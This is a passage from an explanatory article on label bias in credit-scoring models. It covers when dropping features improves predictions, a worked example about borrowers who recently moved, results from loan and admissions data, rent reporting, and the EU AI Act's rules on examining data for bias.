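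These defaults were probably real, because the label came from the platform's own record of loans it had written off. The tool removes defaults that its model rated unlikely, and the model rates default as less likely for borrowers who earn more. The next model would therefore slightly underestimate the risk of lending to high earners. The effect is small and depends on the threshold, as Boddupalli acknowledges. For credit files, the errors the tool would keep are more worrying. If false delinquencies fall mostly on people who already have low scores, the model will rate those delinquencies as likely and the tool will leave them in. Checking a random sample of entries against bills and receipts is slower, but it doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

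### Leaving features out

Adding a feature normally helps a model or does no harm. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove that this can fail when the label is biased. Let $\hat Y_X$ be the best prediction of the recorded label from features $X$, and $\hat Y_{X,Z}$ the best prediction when the model also has feature $Z$. Their proof amounts to the following equation for how much worse the larger model predicts the true outcome:

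$$E[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y^*)^2]-E[(\hat Y_X-Y^*)^2]=E[\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y_{X,Z}\mid X)]-2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},Y^*\mid X)].$$

The variance measures how much the new feature spreads out the predictions for people who otherwise look the same, and it is never negative. The feature improves the predictions only if that spread follows the truth closely enough. This is always the case when the label is accurate or differs from the truth only by independent noise. If the feature pushes predictions in the wrong direction, leaving it out gives better predictions. In a model that is linear in $Z$, this happens when, among people with the same $X$, the feature is positively related to the recorded label and negatively related to the true one, or the reverse.

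Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use arrests as their main example. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from a heavily policed neighborhood has probably committed fewer crimes but is more likely to be arrested again.

A recent move could play the same role in credit. Suppose 200 people each have one collection on file, and half of them moved recently. The movers' collections are more often bills that went to an old address, so 80% of the movers would repay a loan, against 70% of the others. But some of the movers' later bills also go to the old address, so only 60% of them keep a clean record, against 68% of the others. A model trained on these records predicts 60% for movers and 68% for the others if it knows who moved, and 64% for everyone if it doesn't. Compared with the true repayment rates, the first model is off by 20 points for movers and 2 for the others, and the second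 by 16 and 6. The average squared error is 202 with the feature and 146 without it.

A lender can check only half of the condition, because its files show how a feature relates to the recorded label but not to the true one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample, or testing the decision under a range of assumptions. In the health data of Obermeyer and colleagues, which include a true outcome, they compared two models that predicted costs, one from 150 features and the other from 128 that covered only current health. At every program size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who turned out to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. No comparable test seems to exist for credit.

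Boddupalli's loan data illustrate a different risk of dropping features. The table gives the share of later defaulters whom each model flagged.

| Model | Income under $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | Over $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 72.8% | 66.7% | 56.0% |
| Without income | 68.8% | 67.5% | 61.4% |
| Without income or interest rate | 62.8% | 63.7% | 59.2% |

Dropping features narrows the gap between the richest and poorest borrowers from 16.9 points to 3.6, mostly because the model gets worse at flagging low-income defaulters. Only about 3 points of the reduction come from flagging more high-income defaulters.

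Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a test for one feature at a time but no method for choosing a whole set. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose starting with the inputs that experts consider relevant. They worked with admissions staff at a master's program to write 396 criteria, such as coursework and work experience, and had a language model score 1,112 applications on each. They then added a bias in favor of men to the real admissions scores and trained models on the result. A model that used general-purpose numerical summaries of the application text could identify applicants' gender almost perfectly, and as the bias grew, it selected almost no women. The model limited to the criteria chose the class that was strongest by the original scores and most balanced by gender. A model with both kinds of input predicted the biased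 scores better and the original scores worse, as the theorem suggests.

Credit scores already use a short list of hand-picked features, so they have less to gain from this approach than a model that reads whole applications. It may matter more as lenders start using raw bank transactions, which could reveal a great deal about who an applicant is. It does not help when the bias enters through a relevant feature. When Isley and colleagues rewarded certain college majors that were on the list of criteria, the quality of the selected class fell. False late payments in a payment history are the same kind of problem, since no lender would leave payment history out.

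### Whom better data can help

The main objection to all these repairs is that they cannot remove real differences in risk. Bakker and colleagues found that scores already understate the gaps in recorded delinquency between groups, so more accurate data could widen the average gap in scores. In earlier studies, many renters still had subprime scores after rent reporting, and Toh thinks a likely reason is that many of them really are risky borrowers.

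Adding rent data or deleting medical bills probably won't close the racial gap in average scores. But a lender decides on one applicant at a time, and a renter with a thin file who has never missed a payment gains from rent data whether or not the group's average moves. Toh estimates that more than two-fifths of all renters have low or missing scores and no late rent, though some of them have other bad debts. Similarly, Blattner and Nelson estimate that more precise scores would raise approvals of minority mortgage applicants, with each group's true risk held fixed. The people who lose from more accurate data are those whose current files make them look safer than they are, and they exist in every group.

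### The European duty to examine data

Lenders in the United States have little legal reason to look for errors that fall unevenly on different groups. The European Union's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk and will require providers to use representative data and examine it for "possible biases" likely to lead to illegal discrimination.

Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define how a provider should do this or how much effort is enough. The demand for representative data may also not address the larger problem, since wrong labels did more damage than missing people in their experiments. An amendment this year postponed the duties, which will apply to credit scoring from December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
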